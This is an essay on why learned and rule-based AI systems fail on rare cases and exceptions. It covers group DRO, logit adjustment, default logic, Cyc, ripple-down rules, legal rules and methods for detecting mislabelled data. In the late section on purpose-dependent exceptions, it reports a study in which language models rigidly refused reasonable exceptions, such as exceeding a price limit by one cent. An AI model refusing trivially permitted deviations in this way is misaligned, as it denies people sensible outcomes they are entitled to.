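Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that networks can do badly on a group of cases because it is rare, because its signs are subtle, or because its labels are poor. A network for detecting hip fractures caught 98.1 per cent overall, but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of those in one uncommon location. In a collection of limb X-rays, the network did better than average on images showing metal hardware, which is easy to see, although these were only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 per cent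 of the abnormal cases. The signs of that disease are subtle, and the labellers had marked only 60 per cent of such cases as abnormal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find these groups. Experts can list and label the subpopulations in advance, but they may leave out an important one. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but they may miss a group with very few examples. Or a program can cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them and compare the clusters' error rates. In the pneumothorax test, drains appeared in 17 per cent of images in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent in the low-error cluster, which would have been a useful clue. The same method found almost nothing in the limb X-rays.

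One reason to expect such failures is that training pushes deep networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes. If a network has discarded the difference between two kinds of image, clustering its internal representations may not recover it. Hospital records don't reliably supply the missing information, because they often omit technical features of the image that affect performance.

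### Training for the worst group

When engineers do know the groups, they can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, …).

Sagawa and colleagues' version gives each group a weight, raises the weight of groups with high losses, and scales each adjustment to the network by the weight of the example's group. A group with 56 images can then influence training as much as one with thousands. Minimising the worst group's loss also protects against any change in the mix of known groups, because the average loss of a mixture cannot exceed the loss of its worst group.

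On its own, this did little for large networks that had already fitted all their training data. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 per cent with either method. Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by also preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large connection weights or by ending training early. On the bird photographs, they improved results further by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This gives more weight to small groups, whose training error is a less reliable guide to new cases.

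They also compared group DRO with the simpler method of training the network on every group equally often. The table gives accuracy on new cases after tuning. In the language task, the network had to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Equal group frequency: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO: average |
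|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 97.0% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 94.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

These are large gains for a drop of one to four points on average. More recent results are mixed. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied group DRO to Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and got lower losses than ordinary fine-tuning. A modified method that focuses on groups with unusually high losses reduced them by another 34 per cent on average. But *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that a low worst-group loss in training does not carry over to new data without a carefully tuned penalty.

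Correction methods are hard to tune when rare cases are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared several under deliberately harsh conditions, with little data and very few minority-group examples even in the set used for choosing settings. Model selection became unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and another standard method, and the most consistent of them added artificially altered images to the training data. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to an already biased network rather than from the start of training, so this was not quite the usual test of that method.

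Group DRO also requires a group label for each training example, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medical records often lack the information needed to assign one. Guarding against every plausible change in the data doesn't require defining groups, but in experiments reported by *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), it sometimes did worse than ordinary training, with accuracy on the worst group close to zero.

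Some methods try to infer the groups. One trains a weak network first, treats the examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training the final network. This could work for waterbirds on land, which a weak network tends to get wrong. It cannot help with a group absent from the training data, such as traffic officers when the data comes from a town that never uses them.

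### Correcting for class frequency

A related method applies when the rare cases form a class of their own, meaning one of the answers the system can give. A network usually gives each class a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. With ordinary training, these scores partly reflect how common each class was in the data. Logit adjustment removes that advantage. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, choose the class y with the highest value of

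f_y(x) − τ ln π_y,

where f_y(x) is the network's score for class y on input x, π_y is the class's share of the training data, and τ sets the strength of the correction. With a 99-to-1 split and τ = 1, the rare class gains ln 0.99 − ln 0.01 = ln 99, or about 4.6 logits, relative to the common one. In effect, the system now chooses the rare class whenever its original probability is above 1 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

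If the network's probabilities are accurate, this adjustment minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the classes. But it can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the adjusted system gets 90 per cent of each class right. Among 10,000 cases, it will find 90 of the 100 rare ones but mislabel 990 common ones as rare. Only one alarm in twelve will be correct, and overall accuracy will be 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a system that labels every case common. The adjustment is worth making if missing a rare case is far worse than raising a false alarm.

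Menon and colleagues also built the correction into the training loss. This reduced the balanced error from 38.7 to 33.6 per cent on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, and from 53.1 to 48.9 per cent on a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with many rare classes. Most of the error on both collections therefore came from something other than a simple preference for common classes.

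One reason is that the correction for rare classes is often the same for every image. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on many more cats than leopards. It gives a distant leopard a 30 per cent chance of being a leopard, and an actual cat a 33 per cent chance of being one. Any bonus large enough to correct the first answer will also make the network label the cat a leopard. The paper's method instead adjusts the correction according to how the leading candidates compare on each input. This helped most on language tasks and rare-disease diagnosis, but on photograph collections it did little better than a fixed correction for each class.

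*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Dong and Zhong, 2026) compared logit adjustment with five other training losses for identifying cell types from gene activity. Logit adjustment found more of the rare cells than ordinary training did, but its rare-type labels were wrong more often than those of any other loss. It ranked last on average across nine combinations of model and dataset. A loss that gives more weight to classes with few examples did best overall, and improved both the share of rare cells found and the reliability of those labels.

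The correction also works only if the rare cases have their own label. If a hospital's data has one label for all collapsed lungs, adjusting for that label's frequency raises the scores of treated and untreated patients alike, so the network would still rank untreated patients too low relative to treated ones.

Even correctly labelled examples may be too few to learn from. Two of the cell types in Dong and Zhong's tests had only three training examples each, and the networks didn't identify them reliably with any of the six losses. A simple classifier could pick out some of these cells from the networks' internal representations, which suggests that the networks had kept some useful information about them. But that classifier learned from dozens of labelled cells in the test set, so its success may be due more to the extra examples than to the choice of loss. For classes this rare, Dong and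 Zhong recommend collecting more data or letting the system decline to answer.

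## Why do written rules fail on exceptions too?

A programmer can write the rule "penguins don't fly" without any photographs of penguins, and the rule works equally well if only one bird in a million is a penguin. Written rules therefore avoid much of the trouble that learned systems have with scarce examples, but someone has to think of each exception before writing a rule for it.

In August 1982 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used birds to cast doubt on efforts to write common sense down as logic. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we assume it can fly. We also accept that ostriches, penguins, dead birds and birds with casts on their wings can't, and that there are other exceptions nobody has proposed yet. John McCarthy, another founder and the main advocate of logic, drafted a reply the same month, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982). He conceded that adding "unless it is an ostrich"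 to the rule only leads to more additions, including some that no one has ever heard of and that can hardly be part of everyone's common sense.

Nobody can list all the conditions under which a practical rule holds, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add another condition. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who suggests using a bridge, then a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

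Even a complete list of exceptions would not be enough, as Reiter (1978) showed in *On Reasoning by Default*. Suppose the rule is that any bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. To prove that Tweety flies, a program must prove that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich and not any of the other exceptions. If it is told only that Tweety is a bird, it can't prove any of these things, so it can't conclude whether Tweety flies.

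### Rules that hold by default

Reiter's solution was the default rule, which holds unless the system has information that blocks it. In default logic, the system that Reiter (1979) set out in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a default has the form

A(x) : B(x) / C(x).

If we believe A about some individual x, and B is consistent with everything we believe, then we may conclude C. In the commonest kind of default, B and C are the same. "Birds typically fly" becomes

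bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x).

Suppose a program has this default and two firm facts: all penguins are birds, and no penguin flies. We add that Tweety is a bird. Nothing in the program implies that Tweety doesn't fly, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Then we add that Tweety is a penguin. The firm facts now imply that Tweety doesn't fly, so the default no longer applies and the program withdraws its conclusion.

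In ordinary logic, anything that follows from a set of premises still follows when we add more premises, because the original proof is still valid. Logicians call default logic non-monotonic because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. In Reiter's example, a travel program assumes a customer is starting from Palo Alto and plans the whole trip, but the customer turns out to be in Los Angeles. The program can identify which parts of the plan to undo only if it has recorded which conclusions depended on that assumption.

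Default logic covers only claims about what is typical or normal, so its user has to decide which common patterns qualify. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) contrasts "most birds fly" with "most voters prefer Carter". We would assume that a particular bird flies, but a poll showing a majority for Carter is no reason to assume that a voter called Maureen prefers him.

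McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, uses the rule that a bird can fly unless something prevents it. It then assumes that the only obstacles are those implied by the known facts. People can add obstacles in separate statements without rewriting the rule. The obstacles can have exceptions too. McCarthy notes that even an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough.

### When two defaults conflict

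Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If a program applies the Quaker default first, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the Republican default. If it starts with the Republican default, it reaches the opposite conclusion. Default logic allows either conclusion. Researchers call this the Nixon diamond, after the shape of the diagram they draw for it.

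Some conflicts have an obvious answer. Poole (1985) considers an emu called Edna, with one default that birds fly and another that emus don't. We should conclude that Edna doesn't fly, because every emu is a bird and so the emu default is more specific. That principle doesn't help with Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican, because neither group is a subset of the other. Reiter and Criscuolo think a program should draw no conclusion about someone who is both. But adults typically have jobs and full-time students typically don't, and for an adult who studies full time they want the student default to apply.

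A program therefore needs a priority order, and somebody often has to supply it. For example, "green means go" and "a raised arm means stop" conflict when the police officer in the junction raises an arm while the light is green. Neither rule is a special case of the other, because officers also direct traffic where there are no lights. The Vienna treaty gives the officer precedence.

Reiter and Criscuolo supply the order by rewriting the weaker default:

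adult(x) : employed(x) and not student(x) / employed(x).

If the program is told that Maureen is a full-time student, this default no longer applies. If it is told only that she is an adult, it can still conclude that she has a job, because "not a student" only has to be consistent with its beliefs. This improves on Reiter's blocked list, but the exception is again written into the rule, and whoever writes the rule has to foresee the conflict. A system with 1,000 defaults has 499,500 pairs to check. The rewritten defaults can also interact in ways that leave no acceptable set of beliefs.

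### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Suppose Tweety has a wing in a cast. The program will withdraw the conclusion that Tweety can fly only if it has both this fact and a rule that a cast on the wing prevents flight.

Default logic lets a system withdraw a conclusion when it knows about an exception, but it doesn't help the system recognise an exception that nobody wrote down. The system treats an exception missing from its information as if it didn't exist. McCarthy acknowledged this limit in circumscription, which gives the right answer only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account. In a river-crossing puzzle, we assume by convention that there are no unmentioned bridges or sea monsters, but at a real river McCarthy would treat their absence only as a hypothesis.

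Reiter gives an everyday case in which the assumption is safe. If an Air Canada timetable lists no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, there isn't one, because the airline lists all its flights. If the timetable were incomplete, the same reasoning could rule out a flight that exists. The assumption isn't safe at a road junction, because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong there.

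People can often recognize an exception without a list of exceptions. Someone who has never seen a bird with its wing in a cast can work out that it won't fly, because flying requires moving the wing and the cast prevents that. A program could reach the same conclusion if it had enough information about wings and casts. This suggests writing down the general knowledge from which exceptions follow, rather than listing the exceptions.

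### Brittle experts and the Cyc project

Early commercial AI did not have that knowledge. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules from specialists such as doctors. These programs could do well in their own field but fail absurdly just outside it, a weakness researchers called brittleness. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) reports that one of them diagnosed the computer scientist Doug Lenat's Chevy with measles. People writing a medical program would not think to require that the patient be alive, because every doctor takes it for granted.

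The program also gave no sign that anything was wrong. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues (1996) tried a simple remedy: their system issued a warning if any value in a new case lay outside the range of earlier cases that had satisfied the same sequence of rules. This could catch an impossible blood pressure, but it would miss a strange combination of values that were each within the normal range.

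In 1984 Lenat launched Cyc, a project to write the missing common sense into a single database by hand, and he worked on it for the rest of his life. The examples in Lenat (1995) include "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out. Even these have exceptions, since some sleepwalkers eat and many table-tennis tables separate into halves that stand on their own legs.

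According to *CYC*, the project had taken 100 person-years of work by 1995, and its staff had entered about a million statements. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) says the system was meant to start learning on its own by reading once people had entered enough by hand. MIT Technology Review reported only in 2016 that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*). Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the final totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence that the system ever achieved general intelligence.

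In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. The doubled estimate was about right for the labour, but Cyc ended up with 60 times as many rules as the doubled estimate, evidently because common sense also has a long tail of rare cases. The later count may, however, include simple statements that Lenat would not have called rules in 1986.

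It is harder to judge how much Cyc's failure tells us about written knowledge in general, because its company kept the system closed. Outsiders couldn't easily test whether it failed on new cases because it lacked the relevant facts or because it couldn't find and combine the ones it had. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's ideas never spread through AI research partly because the system was closed. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) still saw a use for it in combination with language models. They argued that people can trust a conclusion more if they can inspect each step of the reasoning and trace where each piece of knowledge came from. That makes a mistake easier to find, but someone still has to suspect one. In his obituary for Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*,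 Marcus did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but maintained that its goal of getting machines to reason with common sense "still must be done".

### Patching rules one case at a time

A more modest approach, called ripple-down rules, has had much more success. It attaches each exception to the rule that failed and stores the case that prompted the exception. Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney devised it because the expert system they had built in the 1980s to interpret thyroid tests was increasingly hard to maintain. The system had about 650 rules, and changing one could disrupt others.

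In a simplified example, a rule adds the comment "underactive thyroid" to laboratory reports that show a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, because that is what a high level usually means. For a patient already taking thyroid hormone, the useful comment would be that the dose may be too low. The pathologist rejects the program's comment, compares the new case with the one that prompted the rule, and selects the obvious difference, which is the medication. The program then attaches an exception to the rule for patients who take thyroid hormone. It also stores the new case, so that the pathologist can make the same kind of comparison if the exception later gives a wrong comment.

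The program checks the exception only when the original rule applies, so the exception can't disturb rules elsewhere. The pathologist only has to say how this patient differs from another one, rather than state the general conditions for a correct diagnosis. When the Garvan researchers rebuilt the thyroid system this way, they needed about 550 rules and could add ten an hour, compared with two a day before.

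*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that from 1991 to 1995, St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used a system called PEIRS to comment on about 100 of the 500 laboratory reports it issued each day. One trainee pathologist built nearly all of the system's roughly 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before it went into daily use and the rest after. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new computer system could not exchange cases with it.

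Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that grew out of this work, has customers at more than 90 sites. They have built over 800 sets of rules, which together produce more than 28 million patient reports a year. The largest set has about 16,000 rules. An expert typically takes a minute or two to add a rule. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, roughly 100 hours in total. Most of these figures come from the company, and Paul Compton, who co-invented the method, owns a small stake in it. Still, hospitals have used ripple-down rules for three decades, and this is the best evidence that patching can work.

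The hours fall but don't reach zero. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), a study of the company's logs, also found that experts keep adding knowledge for years. A Zipf-like tail would produce this pattern, though some additions may reflect new tests or changes in medical practice.

Laboratories suit this method unusually well. A PEIRS report could draw on up to 200 kinds of measurement but normally contained no more than 20 results, so the pathologist could see nearly everything the program had used. A delay for checking usually did little harm. Most importantly, someone who could recognise a wrong comment read the reports. But customers now issue over 80 per cent of patient-specific reports without a person checking them. Users can choose which kinds of report to check, but if an unfamiliar exception appears in a kind they don't check, nobody will write the patch until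 a doctor or patient notices the mistake.

### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers met the same difficulties long before computers. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly applies to an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where a judge has to make a choice that the words alone don't determine.

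The roller skates are not quite an exception in the way the penguin is, because it is unclear whether they count as vehicles at all. An ambulance coming for an injured child is a clearer exception, because it is certainly a vehicle but should still be allowed in.

Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, explained such failures by comparing a rule with its purpose. Suppose the purpose of the park rule is peace and quiet. Most vehicles are noisy, so banning vehicles is a reasonable generalisation. But the rule is over-inclusive, in Schauer's terms, because it also bans a silent electric wheelchair, if that counts as a vehicle, and under-inclusive because it allows a loud stereo. Nearly any rule will be both to some degree, because it uses an easily checked feature as a substitute for its purpose.

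Schauer argued that a rule makes no difference if the park keeper can set it aside whenever doing so would serve its purpose better, because the keeper is then really applying the purpose. People value rules partly because rules make decisions predictable and limit the discretion of officials who may be biased, hurried or bad at judging. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer for 2 per cent of visitors and the keeper's own judgement would be wrong for 5 per cent. The park will make fewer mistakes by keeping the rule, even though each one may look stupid to anyone who sees it. Engineers can have similar reasons for imposing hard limits on a driverless car.

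This defence depends on how often the exceptions arise and how much harm they do. It is persuasive for wheelchair users who have to take a longer route, but not for ambulances, so a sensible council would write an exception for them into the rule. Schauer's argument also concerns rules whose failures people have decided to tolerate, so it does not apply to an exception that nobody has considered and that might be disastrous.

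### Reaching new cases and handling exceptions

A rule applies to unfamiliar cases because it ignores most of their details, so it can also miss the one detail that makes a case an exception. There is much better evidence that rules work well on unfamiliar cases than that they handle exceptions well, but people who favour rules often treat these as the same claim.

Ivis, a company that used ripple-down rules for online shopping, provides an example of a written rule that can handle some new cases but fail on others. If a British customer looked at holidays in Spain, its system might suggest a Pacific island with a special offer, assuming the customer wanted sun. That rule would work even for an island added to the catalogue five minutes earlier, with no record of who had bought holidays there, but it would be useless for a customer going to a wedding in Seville. Marcus's rule "don't run into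 big things" has the same weakness, since a large sheet of plastic blowing across a motorway may be safer to hit than to brake for.

The most direct comparison of rules and learning on unfamiliar cases comes from a 2010 IBM project. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes how researchers tried several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses, including ripple-down rules and two methods that learned from examples, a decision tree and a conditional random field. All of them did about equally well on new addresses from the region that had supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like. The rules also had dictionaries that people could update, and both learned methods were far weaker than current language models. So this is good evidence that written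 rules can work well after a distribution shift, but not that they would still beat the best learned systems.

Exceptions have mostly been handled case by case. The pathologists added theirs one at a time and kept the cases that had prompted them, rather than finding a broader rule that made the exceptions unnecessary. Sometimes a deeper rule does remove an exception. For example, a program that understood what wings and casts do would need no separate entry for birds in plaster. But other exceptions, such as "went" as the past tense of "go", can't be worked out from a deeper understanding and have to be learned individually.

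## Which kinds of outlier are hardest?

Whether a company should collect more examples, write a rule or call in a person depends on why its system finds a case difficult. At a green light, there are at least six possible reasons:

1. A mislabelled or corrupted example. The recorder's clock was a few seconds out, so the data pair a picture of a clear green light with the driver's earlier decision to stop.
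2. A rare kind seen a few times. Ten of the million recordings show a police officer stopping traffic under a green light.
3. A new combination of familiar parts. The recordings include many green lights and many officers, but all the officers were at junctions without lights.
4. An element never seen. A sinkhole has opened just past the green light, and no recording contains a sinkhole.
5. A near match. The green light is for the next lane, and the light for the car's own lane is red.
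6. An exception that depends on purpose or authority. Two people in identical police jackets raise a hand under a green light. One is an officer and the other is on the way to a costume party.

The same scene can be a different kind of outlier for different systems. An officer under a green light is a rare case for a company that has ten examples of it, but a new combination for a company that has recorded officers only where there are no lights.

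The table gives the prospects of four remedies. E marks judgements based at least partly on experiments, and A marks those based on argument.

| Kind of outlier | More data | Memory of individual cases | Better abstraction | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled example | Yes, correct labels outvote it (A) | No, at best harmless (E) | Yes, it exposes labels that break the pattern (E) | No, the real scene is ordinary (A) |
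| Rare kind | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes, if it links the case to common ones (A) | Yes, if the system registers its doubt (A) |
| New combination | Little, there are too many combinations (A) | Yes, for the parts (A) | Yes, if it covers how the parts interact (A) | Sometimes, but every part looks familiar (A) |
| Element never seen | Only from somewhere new (E) | No, there is nothing to recall (A) | Yes, if it covers the new thing (A) | Often, very strange inputs are easier to flag (E) |
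| Near match | Yes, if it includes contrasting pairs (A) | Risky, the closest memory gives the wrong answer (A) | Yes, if it uses the decisive detail (A) | Little, nothing may look odd (E) |
| Purpose or authority | No, if the pictures are identical (A) | No, for the same reason (A) | Yes, but only with facts about who and why (A) | Yes, if a person can find out (A) |

Rare kinds of case are the easiest to fix, because more data and memorisation both help. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports on an image network trained on a dataset in which some classes had few examples. When the training method prevented memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 examples. Larger classes sometimes did better without memorisation.

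Memory may also help with new combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves this for a linear model, in which each part of a scene adds a fixed amount to the answer. Such a model could give an officer enough weight to override a green light. But it would give a raised hand the same weight whether it belonged to an officer or to someone hailing a taxi, so the proof doesn't cover cases where one part's meaning depends on another.

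More of the same data doesn't help when a case contains an element the system has never seen, as Marcus found with networks trained only on even numbers. Having the system abstain when it detects such a case is more promising. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared 13 methods for finding difficult training examples. The methods were much better at detecting unrelated images, such as colour photographs among handwritten digits, than valid images with unusual framing. A sinkhole probably falls somewhere between the two.

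### Why near matches and hidden authority are worse

A near match gives the system little reason to lower its confidence. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with language models on a graduate economics exam, similarly found that red herrings did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy. Passing only difficult-looking problems to a person would therefore have missed many of the errors. The parallel isn't exact, because a red herring is a detail the model should ignore, whereas in a near match the model ignores a detail that matters.

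It can be impossible for a self-driving car to tell from camera images alone whether someone has the authority to stop it. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who wear a police jacket and raise a hand at a junction are officers. A program that has only the images does best by always stopping, so it will stop for the five impostors however many images it was trained on. The rule "obey police officers" doesn't help, because the program still can't identify the officers. It needs another source of information, such as a message from the police or a remote assistant who can ask.

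In 2025, even the visible part of this problem was difficult. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested models that process both images and text on traffic gestures, including those of authority figures (*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, 2025). Some models could interpret some gestures, but none was accurate and robust enough to trust.

Exceptions that depend on a rule's purpose are hard for a different reason, because a system may have all the relevant facts and still follow the rule. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared language models with 303 people on cases where a policy gave an awkward result. In one case, 83.3 per cent of the people said they would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement beyond it. Across nearly all the scenarios, the models made exceptions significantly less often than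 people did. Some of those refusals may be defensible for the reasons Schauer gave, since a car that is allowed to run red lights for a good purpose can also misjudge the purpose. But many models also refused to exceed a price limit by one cent, which is harder to defend. The models tested are now well behind the best ones.

### Rare or wrong?

A mislabelled example and a rare one can look much the same during training. The network gets both wrong for a long time, and few other examples support either label. Engineers should correct or delete the mislabelled example but collect more examples like the rare one. If they confuse the two, they may delete the few examples they have of a rare case.

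Early attempts to tell them apart relied on measuring how typical each example was. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, gave every image five scores:

- how much someone must alter the image to change the network's answer;
- how much the answer changes after further training on other images;
- how far different networks agree about it;
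- how confident they are;
- whether networks still classify it correctly when their training adds noise to hide individual examples.

The scores mostly agreed with one another and with the choices of 400 human judges. Where the scores disagreed, the differences helped sort the unusual images into types. Images that did badly only on the last score were often uncommon but legitimate variants, including all the handwritten 1s with serifs in one collection. Images with another pattern of scores were "memorized exceptions", such as those labelled "shirt" that looked like dresses or shorts. That group still included both odd but correctly labelled images and mislabelled ones.

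Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured an image's difficulty using a network's internal representations. A network processes an image in a series of layers. After each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar representations and took a vote among their labels. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every later layer.

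They measured each image's prediction depth both with the image in the training data and with it left out. A mislabelled image typically had a low depth when left out, because the network quickly settled on what the image seemed to show, and a high depth when training forced the wrong label on it. Images from rare sub-classes and corrupted images both had a high depth in either case, so prediction depth could not separate them.

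In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) supplied a network with extra information by randomly flipping and cropping the training images. The extra information should help with examples that are difficult because the network has seen too few like them, but not with examples whose labels are random.

They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In each training set, 20 per cent of the images were noisy, with shuffled labels, 20 per cent were atypical and 60 per cent were typical. In one version, the atypical images appeared once and the typical ones twice. In the other, the atypical images were those least consistent with the rest of the collection, as measured with earlier networks.

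They then trained some networks without altering any images, some with every image altered, and some with targeted alterations. The targeted method altered every image for the first three passes through the data. After that, it altered only the 20 per cent of images for which the network assigned the lowest probability to the given label.

Without alterations, the network's probabilities for atypical and noisy images overlapped more and more, until the two groups were indistinguishable. Altering every image separated them much better, although the network began to memorise noisy labels late in training. Targeted alteration kept them apart throughout. The version based on how often images appeared also raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images to 83.1 per cent, from 67.7 per cent when every image was altered and 60.7 per cent when none were. On CIFAR-100 it was less accurate than altering every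 image, with 48.8 per cent against 54.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that the two groups respond differently to extra information, but the test was fairly easy. An image that appears once instead of twice isn't necessarily unusual. Seedat and colleagues also found that random wrong labels are much easier to detect than plausible ones, such as "truck" on a picture of a car. D'souza and colleagues show the separation only in plots and give no error rate for sorting individual images. Flipping a picture of one officer also may not teach a network much about other officers.

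Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) used forgetting to distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a network on half the data until it reproduced every label, then trained it on the other half and recorded when it forgot each example from the first. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly because the second half contained many similar examples with the correct label. Rare examples took longer to forget because little in the second half contradicted them. In a collection of film reviews, one of the sentences it forgot soonest was "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which had been labelled negative.

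Maini and colleagues couldn't tell from forgetting time how rare an example was, so they combined it with how long the network took to learn the example. Learning speed isn't always reliable, though. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic memorised wrong labels faster than right ones.

### Better detectors, and what they still miss

More recent methods track the network's uncertainty throughout training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this uncertainty after each training pass using entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many labels. The entropy counts as positive if the label the network rates most probable matches the given one, and as negative if it doesn't. These signed values are then added up across passes. For a difficult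 but correctly labelled example, the signed entropy usually starts negative and turns positive, while for a mislabelled one it stays negative.

This method beat ten other detectors on medical images, but it is far from reliable. When Li and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels on skin images to plausible wrong ones, their method's F1 score was 48 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled images that the method flags. If those shares were equal, just over half the flagged images would be correctly labelled.

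Rare classes suffer most from such false alarms. *CARE* (2026) explains that networks tend to be less confident about classes with few examples, so a single confidence threshold for all classes rejects too many correct labels in the rare ones. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* with a small artificial dataset in which one class made up 10 per cent of the examples. Each class had five wrong labels, but the ten examples that an ordinary detector trusted least all came from the smaller class. After they adjusted the network's confidence to match its actual accuracy, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

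Engineers can't use any of these scores to identify which kinds of difficulty a new dataset contains, a limitation Seedat and colleagues point out in the methods they tested. Someone still has to look at the flagged examples. If wrong labels go unnoticed, the damage may be limited. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models could memorise some wrong labels in reasoning tasks while still using the general method they had learned.

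The confusion between rare and wrong examples also affects tests. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on 50,000 photographs that people had carefully relabelled. All 66 got the same 1,892 wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole collection. Only 11 per cent of these failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. A test of rare cases built from the examples every system gets wrong would therefore contain mostly labelling mistakes.

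Programming tasks have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 74 per cent of the tasks a model never solved had tests that rejected valid solutions, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirements to faulty tasks, the model succeeded in about two more of every eight attempts. Even when a mathematics problem is sound, a model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve it. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) warns that treating such problems as intrinsically hard can lead researchers to discard some that the model can solve.

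### Rarity is not importance

Once engineers know that a failure is genuine, they have to decide whether it is worth fixing. Carlini and colleagues suggest that mistakes on memorised exceptions may matter less than mistakes on typical examples. That is sensible for a shirt that looks like a dress, since people might disagree about the label, but it would be a bad policy for the untreated collapsed lungs that the X-ray network missed, which can be fatal.

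The expected cost of a failure is

frequency of the case × chance that the system fails on it × harm per failure.

Suppose low sun on a green light occurs 1,000 times in a million approaches and makes a car hesitate half the time. If each delay costs $1, the expected cost is $500 per million approaches. An officer stops traffic under a green light only ten times in a million. If the car drives on half the time and the harm averages $100,000, the expected cost is $500,000. The second situation is 100 times rarer, but its expected cost is 1,000 times higher. A green light wrapped in tinsel might be rarer still, at one in a million, but if it never causes more than a $1 delay, it costs at most $1 per million approaches and is less urgent to fix.

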